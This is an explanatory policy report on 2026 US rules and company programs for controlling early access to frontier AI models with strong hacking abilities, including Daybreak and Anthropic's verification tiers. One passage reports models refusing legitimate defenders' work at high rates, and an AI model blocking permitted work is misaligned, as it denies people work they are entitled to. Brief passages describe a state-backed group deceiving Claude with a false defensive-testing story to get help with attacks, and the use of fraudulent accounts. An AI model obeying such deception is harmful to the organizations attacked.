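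Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* begins with a classified benchmark, a set of tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", which would include finding and exploiting flaws in software. The Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Security Agency (NSA), which is the Defense Department's electronic intelligence agency, develop the tests and set the threshold. The director of the NSA then decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The director doesn't need other officials' agreement but must consult several of them, including the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House.

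The law firm Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* notes that the federal government had previously relied on computing thresholds, such as the number of operations used in training. A developer can calculate that number itself, but it can't run a classified test, so it has to ask the government, which shares its assessments "as appropriate". As written, the order's definition would exclude a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking.

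A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, with protections for the developer's secrets. Under the order, these 30 days come before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners", though news reports usually describe them as the 30 days before public release. The order doesn't limit how long the partners can have the model before the public does. For example, if a lab wants its partners to have a model on October 1, the government could have it from September 1. If the lab then waits three weeks after the partners get it to release it publicly, the public gets it on October 22, 51 days after the government did.

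The developer and the government choose the partners together. Under the order, early access is meant to promote "secure innovation" and to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The second purpose is easier to apply. If a new model can find unknown flaws in banking software, a bank that gets it a month before criminals do can repair its systems first.

The final clause of section 3 provides that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have created such a requirement anyway without authority from an existing or new statute. But the clause covers only section 3, and another part of the order preserves agencies' existing legal powers. Commerce could therefore use export controls against Anthropic ten days later without contradicting the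 order's text, whatever the problems with its export law argument.

### What the order leaves open

The order is much more specific about who designates a model than about who gets to use it.

| Question | What the order provides |
|---|---|
| Who can be a trusted partner? | Two purposes for early access, but no definition or criteria |
| Who chooses for the government? | "The Federal Government", with no office named |
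| Who decides if the developer and the government disagree? | Nothing |
| How long do partners have the model before the public? | Nothing |
| Can foreign companies or governments be partners? | Nothing |
| How does a partner lose its status? | Nothing |
| Can a rejected company appeal? | No procedure, and no right that anyone can enforce in court |
| Must anyone publish the list of partners? | No |

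A company that applies to become a validated end user knows which four departments will vote and what they will consider, but the order doesn't specify who will choose trusted partners or what they will consider. The law firm Fenwick warned that the selection process could matter as much as the models if partners get capabilities that their competitors have to wait for.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

The government began choosing first users before it had finished designing the process. On June 24, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company would release its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to two people who spoke to The Information. A source told Axios that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model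 release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

OpenAI confirmed the request when the preview began on June 26. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, the company says it is starting with trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Sharing this information does not imply that officials had to approve the partners, but Altman wrote in a memo to employees that the government was approving access customer by customer, according to Quartz (2026). Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) also reports that the government had approved the roughly 20 participating companies. OpenAI did not name them, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

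The preview covered all three versions of the model, including Luna, the cheapest. OpenAI judged that even Sol, the strongest, was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks. In tests on the software behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete, working attack by itself. OpenAI acknowledged that its tests could not cover every way people might combine the model with other tools.

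No public document shows that the NSA had designated GPT-5.6 as a covered frontier model by then, and the framework for reviewing such models was not due until August 1. So although the preview resembled the process in the order, it was based on a request from two White House offices.

It was also short. Axios reported on July 8, twelve days after the preview began, that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light for a broad launch", according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The timing was in line with OpenAI's prediction of a general release within weeks.

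Far fewer customers got access to GPT-5.6 than to Mythos 5 on the same day, although OpenAI said GPT-5.6 had its strongest safeguards yet. Officials gave no public reason for the difference, but it may be because Anthropic already had a program for sharing its Mythos models with selected organizations.

### Customer lists and the clearinghouse

In mid-July CNBC reported that the government was taking over the choice of early users more generally. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the report to two people familiar with the matter. The new system would also apply to the companies' own early-access programs, Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. According to Quartz (2026), the labs would need the government's agreement before bringing partners into a model launch, and decisions would go through a new government program called Gold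 Eagle.

The White House had launched Gold Eagle on July 14 to coordinate work on software vulnerabilities, according to the law firm Mintz (2026). That purpose matches a separate part of Executive Order 14409, which calls for a clearinghouse where companies and agencies share the work of finding and repairing flaws. The order gives the clearinghouse no role in deciding who may use a model. If CNBC's sources were right, officials had expanded Gold Eagle's role.

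A White House official denied that the administration approves releases. "Decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies," the official told reporters.

Better evidence came on October 30, when the government had to describe the records it was withholding in a lawsuit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes the government's index. The index lists 28 records, dated June 25 to September 17, in which officials told AI labs which trusted partners were cleared for early access to a covered model. All were emails except one letter from Commerce. The government said it had drawn the partners from confidential customer lists submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director.

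The index is the government's own account, so it is stronger evidence than anything from an unnamed official. It shows that the government was clearing partners by name and was still doing so ten weeks after GPT-5.6 was approved. It doesn't show how many names officials rejected or whether a lab could have given a rejected customer access anyway, and it doesn't confirm that Gold Eagle made the decisions.

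The White House official's denial could still be literally true, because the official was talking about approval to release a model, while the index is about approval of its first users. The distinction makes little difference to a customer waiting for access.

### The unpublished framework

The index also lists a seven-page document dated July 31, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". On August 3 a White House official said the framework had met its deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The White House has not published the final version, and the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, reports that only participating companies may see it.

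The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. The official defended the secrecy by saying that the administration did not have to "broadcast" unclassified material to everyone. But in October the government withheld the document partly under the freedom of information exemption for classified national security information. Officials may have classified some or all of it by then.

Outsiders have learned about the framework mainly from people who attended or heard about White House meetings with the industry on August 4. According to unnamed sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a covered model is a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities that poses national security risks. The sources said the framework did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". If they are right, the definition is broader than the order's, which concerns only hacking ability.

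The same sources said that during the government's 30 days, developers would have to store the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and keep detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review. The government reportedly encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for release, which makes sense because an early version may have different abilities and weaker safeguards. But a late review leaves the developer less time to fix a problem without delaying the launch.

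Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are reportedly exempt, although the order refers simply to "AI models" and doesn't require the exemption. The exemption makes practical sense after release, because a list of trusted partners has little effect once anyone can have a copy. Before release, however, the developer of an open model could give defenders early access, just as a closed developer can. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials told companies they were considering extending the framework to open models.

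### How does a customer become a trusted partner?

In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership of the program as one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America and reported widespread confusion about it. The government has not published an application form or named an office that accepts requests.

If officials pick partners from the labs' customer lists, a company's best chance is to become a lab's customer and ask to be listed. This would favor large companies that already spend heavily on AI. It would also give the labs a good deal of influence, since officials are less likely to clear a customer whose name they have never seen.

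A small water utility in Nebraska, for example, might have no contract with any frontier lab. Section 2 of the order should help because it directs the Department of Homeland Security to make cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate", easier to get for operators such as "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities". But the order does not make the utility a trusted partner or provide money for a subscription, and the government has not published how many small operators have received early access. The utility might benefit indirectly if its software supplier is a partner and fixes the flaws the model finds.

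Allied governments also have no clear way to become first users. The order does not mention them, and in August the industry still didn't know whether they could qualify, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed sharing with foreign governments as unresolved.

Meanwhile, allies have sought access from the companies themselves. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that at the start of July the European Commission already had access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI cybersecurity model, and hoped to get Anthropic's Mythos through Project Glasswing. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that partner countries should help shape the controls and apply similar standards, rather than have rules imposed on them. Without a role in the process,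 a government that had negotiated access with a lab could still miss out on the next model because officials in Washington had not cleared it.

The order mentions independent researchers only as people with whom the government may share its assessments, and doesn't promise them access to the model. OpenAI let outside testers of its choice attack GPT-5.6's safeguards before and during the preview, but put off publishing its full set of evaluation results until general release. Other researchers therefore had to rely on OpenAI's description of the model during the weeks when the government was deciding who could use it.

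### Is it voluntary?

The White House calls the process voluntary and says its purpose is defensive. The order's text supports the first claim. It contains no penalty for refusing to take part, and a developer can ignore it and release a model without breaking any law.

Critics reply that a company has to consider what else the government might do. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, called the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The left-leaning Center for American Progress largely agreed, arguing that the export controls on Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer. On this view, when officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks later, the company already knew it might face similar controls if it refused.

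The timing and Kessler's remark to Congress about the tools BIS has for restricting a model both fit this argument. But OpenAI said it agreed because the preview was the quickest way to a general release while it worked with the administration on a "repeatable process". A company might make that choice to keep good relations with officials even if it expected no punishment. OpenAI probably had both considerations in mind.

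A better test of whether cooperation is voluntary would be a case in which a lab rejected the government's advice about partners and released its model anyway. The nearest known case is the dispute over Fable 5, although that model was already on the market and the two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. It is the only public example of what happens when officials say a company has refused, and it ended in compulsion. Although the order itself is voluntary, that word has poorly described a developer's position since June 12.

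OpenAI objected that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. OpenAI has an obvious commercial interest in selling its models sooner, but its point about defenders is sound, because a preview does not make a hospital outside the approved group any safer. The October index suggests that the practice was becoming the default for at least the medium term, since officials were still sending labs the names of partners in mid-September.

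### Does a restricted preview help defenders?

The security argument for a preview depends on defenders getting a useful tool before attackers have an equivalent one. Even Sacks, who later criticized the restrictions, agreed there was some truth in Anthropic's warnings about Mythos's hacking abilities. A short delay before wider release could be worthwhile if the first users include the companies that maintain widely used software, because one fix can protect millions of customers.

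Delaying access to GPT-5.6 achieves less if attackers can already download a comparable Chinese model. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that, according to two security evaluations, Chinese systems had caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity. Sacks warned in the same month that limiting access to American models would undermine the strategy of winning the AI race through innovation.

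No one outside the process knows whether the 20 or so GPT-5.6 customers were well placed to protect others. They could have been makers of operating systems and electrical equipment, or simply OpenAI's biggest accounts. Twelve days is also not much time to find serious flaws, write repairs and get users to install them. The government could resolve some of these doubts by publishing how many flaws the customers found and repaired, without naming the customers or describing the flaws.

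### Who might the process favor?

Smaller labs complained in August that the government had worked out the framework with their largest competitors. Fortune (2026) reported that much of the industry still did not know the thresholds, the covered models or the list of trusted partners. Companies that commented on the draft could have steered it toward security measures they already had.

But the largest labs also bear most of the burden. According to Axios's sources, many companies with less advanced systems will probably fall outside the framework, so they can release a model without waiting 30 days. A small lab is at a disadvantage when its next model might cross the threshold, because it has to plan a launch, and perhaps build a high-security environment, without having seen the rules. Publishing the framework would remove most of this disadvantage, even if the benchmark stayed classified.

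Favoritism toward particular customers is harder to rule out. If one of two competing security companies gets a model three weeks early, it can offer better protection and win the other's clients. Nobody outside the process can check whether officials chose that company for its skill, its existing contract with a lab or its political connections.

The Center for American Progress describes an extreme case in which the administration secretly gives the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, early access before an election. Access for a party committee would not clearly serve the order's aim of protecting critical infrastructure, but officials could try to justify it as "secure innovation", a term the order doesn't define. The rejected committee would have no right under the order to challenge the decision and might never learn of it.

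Before the order was signed, the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argued that a government that can block a lab's revenue could extract concessions from the lab, at first for the public good and later to control speech. Anthropic's promises to the government over Fable 5 were about security, and there is no public evidence that officials have demanded political promises or chosen partners as a political reward.

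Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that officials were deciding "company by company" who gets a new model: "No law. No process. No oversight." She is broadly right about the law, since the order cites no specific statute for selecting partners. There is now some process, though Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the June version an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. Khan thought the administration had dismissed some of the risks and so had not hired the experts it needed. A shortage of experts would explain June's improvised decisions without any favoritism, but a rejected customer could not tell which of the two was the reason.

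## How do AI companies vet customers for restricted models?

AI companies had their own ways of choosing customers before the White House began approving names on their customer lists. OpenAI's program for cybersecurity work is called Daybreak, and Anthropic's is called the Cyber Verification Program. Both companies offer the same model with different safeguards, depending on what each customer has proved about itself.

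### One model, different safeguards

A request to a hosted model can fail because screening software blocks it or sends it to a weaker model, or because the developer trained the model to refuse. A company can loosen the screening for one customer by changing an account setting, but it has to train a new version of the model to change what the model itself refuses.

Companies check who is asking because the wording of a request often doesn't reveal its purpose. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer repairing a program or a criminal planning to attack one. Users may also lie about their purpose. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about 30 organizations, partly by telling Claude it was doing defensive tests for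 a real security company.

In August 2026 OpenAI measured how much its safeguards matter by sending several models requests that involved advanced attack techniques. The results are in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026):

| Model and level of access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
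| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue, the lower tier, removes the screening from GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test that covered only advanced requests, this made almost no difference to how often the model refused, so nearly all the refusals came from its training. The test doesn't show how much Blue helps with routine defensive work, such as analyzing malware. OpenAI trained another version, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to refuse less.

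Anthropic relies more on screening. Like the earlier pair, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are one model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Fable can look for software flaws but can't develop exploits, and it passes requests for exploits to an older model. The screening also hinders customers with no interest in hacking. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, presumably because the safeguards interrupted some tasks.

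### How Daybreak grew

In February 2026, OpenAI began piloting Trusted Access for Cyber, a program with three levels of access. Ordinary users could use its GPT-5.3-Codex model with screening for suspicious activity. People who verified their identity, and companies that requested access for a team, faced fewer interruptions. Researchers who needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only group.

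In April OpenAI said it was expanding its trusted-access program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber for the most thoroughly vetted users. The company's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) promised "clear, objective criteria", such as identity checks, and said OpenAI didn't want to decide centrally "who gets to defend themselves".

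A month later, the levels had become three versions of one model. *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5-Cyber for vetted defenders* (Tarre, 2026) describes ordinary GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialized work such as penetration testing, in which a company hires people to attack its own systems. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber to accept more security requests from a smaller group of users and did not intend it to be much more skilled than GPT-5.5.

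OpenAI introduced the names Blue and Red on August 10. Days earlier, it had delayed its next model, Astra, because Astra reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

### Joining Daybreak as an individual

Ines Duarte, a hypothetical freelance researcher, looks for flaws in open-source software. To apply for Daybreak Blue, she must be at least 18 and have an eligible paid plan. She then turns on Advanced Account Security, which disables passwords and sign-in codes sent by email or text message. OpenAI requires at least two secure sign-in methods, including a physical security key, which is a small device holding a secret that nobody can copy to another device.

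Ines can verify her identity only after that. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (Willison, 2026) reports that in April this meant photographing a government-issued ID, which the company Persona processed. She also selects the key she will use for Daybreak. OpenAI can refuse her even if she completes every step.

The key protects Ines's account against a thief who has her password, but it can't stop her from doing paid work for someone OpenAI would have rejected. OpenAI has to catch that through monitoring.

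### Joining Daybreak as an organization

A company applies to OpenAI through an administrator, who describes its security skills, the work it wants to do and the account it will use. Governments apply separately. OpenAI considers identity, risk and intended use, along with the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". That last factor is hard to reconcile with the objective criteria OpenAI promised in April, because it requires a judgment about how useful the applicant is to everyone else. A large contract with OpenAI doesn't guarantee approval.

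Only organizations can apply for Red, which needs separate approval. Red members can use GPT-5.6-Cyber. The newer GPT-6 Cyber requires another approval, and Harrow would have to list the network addresses it will connect from.

Approval takes effect only when an administrator turns Daybreak on for particular employees or software projects. For most newer models, users must also turn it on for their requests. A company that runs a public chatbot on OpenAI's models can therefore reduce refusals for its security team without reducing them for the chatbot's users.

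How often a request is refused depends on both the model and the customer's tier. The Blue tier reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra keep their standard safeguards unless the customer has Red. Individuals can't apply for Red, so Ines has to choose between the newest models and fewer refusals.

Members may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they can't resell access or build it into a product. The rules are less clear for a company like Harrow, which could have a client's permission to test a website, because OpenAI also bans extending Daybreak to "third-party customers" or customer-facing work. OpenAI refers such companies to its partner program, whose members include Accenture, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare. Partners use the models to serve their customers but, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted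 hands* (2026), don't give them direct access.

### Losing access to Daybreak

Ines can lose her approval if she turns off Advanced Account Security, removes her only qualifying key or switches to an ineligible plan. Fixing the problem doesn't restore her access. If the problem involved account security, she must verify her identity again, and OpenAI may still refuse her. OpenAI says its support staff can't overturn a verification decision or explain the checks behind it.

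She could also lose access through no fault of her own. OpenAI found a technical error in its verification process, removed some individual Blue accounts and apologized. The people affected had to reapply under the current rules, and approval wasn't guaranteed. In its notice, OpenAI didn't say how many accounts it had removed or whether the error had let in anyone who should have failed verification.

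### From Project Glasswing to three tiers

Anthropic began with a small group it chose itself. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview to 11 named partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company wanted defenders to fix such flaws before other models gained the same skills.

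In June Anthropic gave 150 more organizations access to its Mythos model, in fields such as power, health care and communications. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that this brought the total to about 200 and that Anthropic declined to name the new ones. A week later Anthropic released Fable 5, the first Mythos-level model for the general public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier the company had considered all existing safeguards insufficient.

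Security professionals outside Glasswing could apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which at first covered only Anthropic's less powerful Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers in October, all with access to Mythos. The table shows the terms in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
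|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Investigating attacks, analyzing malware, confirming flaws | Authorized penetration testing and exploit development | Authorized attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organizations | Organizations | Organizations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

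Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access. Anthropic moved existing Glasswing members into this tier without requiring new approval for current models. To qualify, a power company that runs a grid must also show that it has permission to test such systems and explain what work it can't do with Red Team Access.

### What Anthropic asks applicants to prove

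Ines can apply for Defense Access with a physical ID and perhaps a live selfie. If Harrow applies, it gives its legal name, address and registration number, describes its work and attests to its security controls. For Red Team Access, the controls include background checks on staff, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic.

A testing company must also show that it does this kind of work, with at least one item from a list, such as a recognized accreditation or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalog of software flaws. Without one, Harrow needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a recent contract, report or client reference. A new company would fail the one-year rule, but it could still qualify by finding a flaw and getting a CVE credit under its own name.

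These documents are good evidence that a company is real and competent, but weaker evidence of what its employees will do with the model. Anthropic relies partly on the company's own description of its controls, whereas a data center seeking validated end-user status must agree to visits by American inspectors.

The approval covers only work on Harrow's own systems and independent research such as bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Harrow needs a second approval for each service that involves testing for clients. Its staff would have to operate the model themselves and review everything before the client saw it.

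Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. It also enforces user limits automatically. If a Red Team organization exceeds 75 users in Anthropic's developer console, all its workspaces there lose access until it is back within the limit.

### Ownership, region and the customer's own customers

Ownership can disqualify an applicant before anyone assesses its skills. In September 2025 Anthropic barred organizations that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in regions it doesn't serve, such as China. The ban covers all of Anthropic's services, including public models such as Fable, and applies wherever the customer operates, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Frankfurt can't use them.

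The rule resembles BIS's head-office test but isn't identical. Suppose two unrelated Chinese companies each own 30% of a French business and a French family owns the rest. The business may have no Chinese ultimate parent, so it could pass BIS's test. It would fail Anthropic's rule, on a plain reading, because the Chinese stakes add up to 60%. To apply the rule, Anthropic has to find those stakes, but the business details it asks applicants to prepare do not include a list of owners.

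Anthropic can also ban accounts that try to connect from places it doesn't serve, according to Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits*. OpenAI's Daybreak instructions mention that the program isn't available in every region but don't describe an ownership test.

An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* adds broader grounds for refusing an organization. Anthropic considers whether someone might divert the model's abilities and whether a government could compel the organization to share its access, so an honest company could be refused because of the laws where it operates. Anthropic is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they may pass on the capabilities or use them for other purposes.

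### Access for biomedical research

Biology creates a similar problem because knowledge that helps a scientist develop a drug can sometimes help someone else make a weapon. Fable answers basic biology and medical questions but sends research and development requests to Anthropic's Opus models.

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, gives professionals access to Mythos with safeguards designed for their research. The other safeguards stay in place, so approval for drug research doesn't unlock hacking. When Mythos 5.1 launched, only a set of US organizations could use it, but Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* now invites life scientists to apply. Anthropic has published much less about what life scientists must prove than about what security teams must prove.

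The program could matter a good deal to researchers, because a laboratory that can't get approval has to work with a weaker model. In one laboratory test, nearly half of the proteins Mythos 5.1 designed to attach to particular targets were usable, compared with the 10–15% typical in the field.

### Comparing the two programs

The table compares the published terms of the two cybersecurity programs.

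| | OpenAI Daybreak | Anthropic Cyber Verification Program |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Identity, risk, intended use and value to cybersecurity | Identity, type of work, legal environment, end customers and security controls |
| Proof required | ID and a hardware key for individuals; organizational review for companies | ID for individuals; business details for companies, plus evidence of testing work for Red Team Access |
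| Monitoring | Monitoring for misuse | Automated flags with human review by default |
| Data retention | Set separately; approval doesn't include zero retention | 30 days by default for Mythos, with exemptions for some organizations |
| After a refusal | May retry if offered; support can't overturn the decision | Can reapply after seven days |
| Published numbers | A plan in April for thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams | About 200 organizations with Mythos access in June |

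An AI company can't review customers' requests unless they are stored. But a bank may not want an AI company to store details of unrepaired flaws in its systems. Anthropic is developing a system that keeps the data on customers' own cloud infrastructure and runs automated checks there. By default, customers would also do any human review, so Anthropic would depend on them to investigate their own employees.

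### How well does vetting keep attackers out?

Neither company appears to have published figures that would answer this, such as how many approved accounts it later caught misusing a model. Most of the public evidence concerns how useful the models are to defenders, and even that evidence is mixed. Anthropic (2026) reports that Glasswing's partners found many flaws but that the project has not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* reports that the slow part is now checking, disclosing and repairing the flaws.

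Identity checks make it harder to use fake accounts in bulk. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy its models' abilities. Those were ordinary accounts, and getting as many through checks that require a physical ID and sometimes a live selfie would be far more expensive. But an attacker who needs only one account could pay a qualified person to apply, or could take a job at an approved company.

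Stolen credentials are another risk, particularly API keys, the codes that let software use a model without a person signing in. Anyone who copies a key can use it until it expires. Anthropic makes Defense Access customers replace their keys every seven days, though a thief could still do a lot of damage in that time. From December 15, 2026, it will no longer accept long-lived keys for that tier.

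Cloud companies such as Amazon also sell access to these models, but customers can't avoid vetting by going through them. OpenAI requires the same approval for customers who use its models through Amazon (*Daybreak models are now available on AWS*, 2026), and Anthropic makes applicants prove that they control the cloud account. Monitoring customers after approval is harder. OpenAI acknowledged in April that it may know less about who is making a request, and why, on another company's platform. Anthropic limits its program on Amazon Bedrock because that service doesn't yet support human review of safety flags.

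A safer option is to give customers the model's results without access to the model. Claude Security, an Anthropic product, uses Mythos to scan a customer's code and returns a list of flaws and suggested repairs. The customer can't ask Mythos for an exploit, as Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains. This could help a small hospital that would never qualify for Red Team Access, but it is less useful to a researcher who needs to try unusual ideas.

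### Refusals of legitimate users

According to Axios, the leading models were refusing many defenders' requests at high rates in August. Vetting can fix this quickly. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom Claude's safeguards blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved that afternoon. But that is only one case, and Anthropic says Red Team reviews are taking longer than its two-week target because of high demand. Even approved customers can have lawful work blocked.

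The companies' choices also affect competition. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that access to models is now a source of advantage in the cybersecurity industry, alongside talent, data and infrastructure. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which were founding members of Glasswing and are also OpenAI partners, get the same kind of head start over rivals as the government's trusted partners.

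### Open-weight models

None of these checks works on a model whose weights anyone can download. Before release, the developer can train it to refuse dangerous requests, but a skilled user can often undo that with further training.

When OpenAI started its program in February, it predicted that many models with strong cyber skills, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available. It gave this as a reason to get its own models to defenders first.

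If Chinese models have caught up on cybersecurity, as the two evaluations reportedly found, refusing Harrow does little to stop an attacker who can download one of those models. Vetting is more useful while a model is well ahead of anything available for download. The companies could relax the rules for older models as open ones catch up. OpenAI already does something similar by giving Blue members fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol than on GPT-6.2 Sol.

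## Who can inspect or contest a designation?

If OpenAI refuses Ines Duarte, the hypothetical researcher, she may be able to try again, but nobody outside the company can overrule it. Government designations vary more. A company can appeal to the head of BIS if the agency refuses it a license, but if officials reject it as a trusted partner, it may never learn that a lab proposed it.

| Scheme | Who decides | What is public | How long it lasts | Reports | Appeal |
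|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validated end user | ERC, unanimously | Main factors, names and approved items, but not the full conditions | No expiry date | Data centers report inventory, use and customers twice a year | None in the ERC's procedures |
| Entity List | ERC, by majority | Standard for listing, names and a brief reason | Until the ERC removes the entry | None from the listed company | Written request to the ERC, whose decision is final |
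| Individual license | BIS, with other departments | Review policy, but usually not applicants or decisions | Usually four years | Depends on the license | To the head of BIS |
| Is-informed letter | BIS | Legal grounds, but usually not the letter | Until BIS withdraws it | Depends on the letter | Apparently to the head of BIS |
| Trusted partner | Developer and federal officials | Neither criteria nor names | Unknown | Unknown | None in the executive order |
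| Company programs | The company, jointly with the government for Anthropic's top tier | Broad criteria and a few names | Until the company withdraws access | The company monitors use | Reapplying, at most |

Whether decisions about validated end-user (VEU) status can be appealed is less certain than the table suggests. BIS's *Part 756* allows appeals by anyone "directly and adversely affected" by one of the agency's administrative actions, and its list of exceptions doesn't mention refusals of VEU status. BIS could argue that a refusal was the ERC's decision, not its own. Losing the status is harder to appeal, because BIS withdraws it by amending a regulation, and the appeals procedure doesn't cover regulations.

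### Why license information is secret

The Export Control Reform Act requires BIS to keep most licensing information from the public. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement*, this includes applications, licenses, decisions, evidence from investigations and requests for advisory opinions. A company seeks VEU status through an advisory opinion request, so BIS keeps the application secret but publishes the company's name if it succeeds. The Secretary of Commerce can release the information if that would be in the national interest.

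The D.C. Circuit's *WI Proj Nuc Arms v. COMM* (2003) explains that Congress had put a similar rule in the Export Administration Act, which preceded the 2018 act.

Some of this secrecy is justified. An application can contain a seller's prices, quantities and customers, and companies might tell BIS less if their competitors could read it. Publishing refusals could also help smugglers. If BIS revealed that it had turned down three of five Malaysian buyers, a smuggler would know to approach the other two. Publishing the evidence behind a refusal could expose an informant, or show a foreign army which of its suppliers American intelligence had noticed.

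These reasons apply much less to annual totals. BIS could publish how many chips it approved for each country, which would identify few buyers and no informants.

Congress can see more than the public. BIS must provide licensing information when the chair or senior minority member of a responsible committee requests it. Neither member can publish confidential material unless the full committee determines that withholding it is contrary to the national interest. The minority party therefore needs votes from the majority to release confidential records.

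People can also sue for records under the Freedom of Information Act. In September 2023 the law firm Husch Blackwell asked for records about BIS's decision to put its client YMTC, a Chinese memory chip maker, on the Entity List. WorldECR (2025) reports that a federal judge refused to end the case in BIS's favor because the agency had not adequately explained why it could withhold the documents. The ruling came two years after the request and did not order BIS to release them.

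### The China licenses released in November 2026

On November 19, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published records of BIS's decisions on applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X chips to China. BIS had agreed to consider applications for this type of chip case by case. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, a Florida Republican, called the release the most detailed disclosure in the history of the Export Control Reform Act. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) attributes the release to Mast's powers under the act and doesn't mention a vote of the full committee.

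BIS approved 21 applications covering 879,868 chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). That was about a quarter of the 3,444,160 chips companies had applied to sell.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that among the main buyers, ByteDance and Tencent, with their subsidiaries, could each buy 150,000 chips, half from Nvidia and half from AMD. Alibaba, DiDi and Kuaishou could each buy 75,000, Baidu 43,000 and the carmaker BYD 4,000. BIS probably capped each buyer at 75,000 chips per supplier, since that figure recurs so often. Nvidia had asked to send Tencent 445,000 H200s in a single application.

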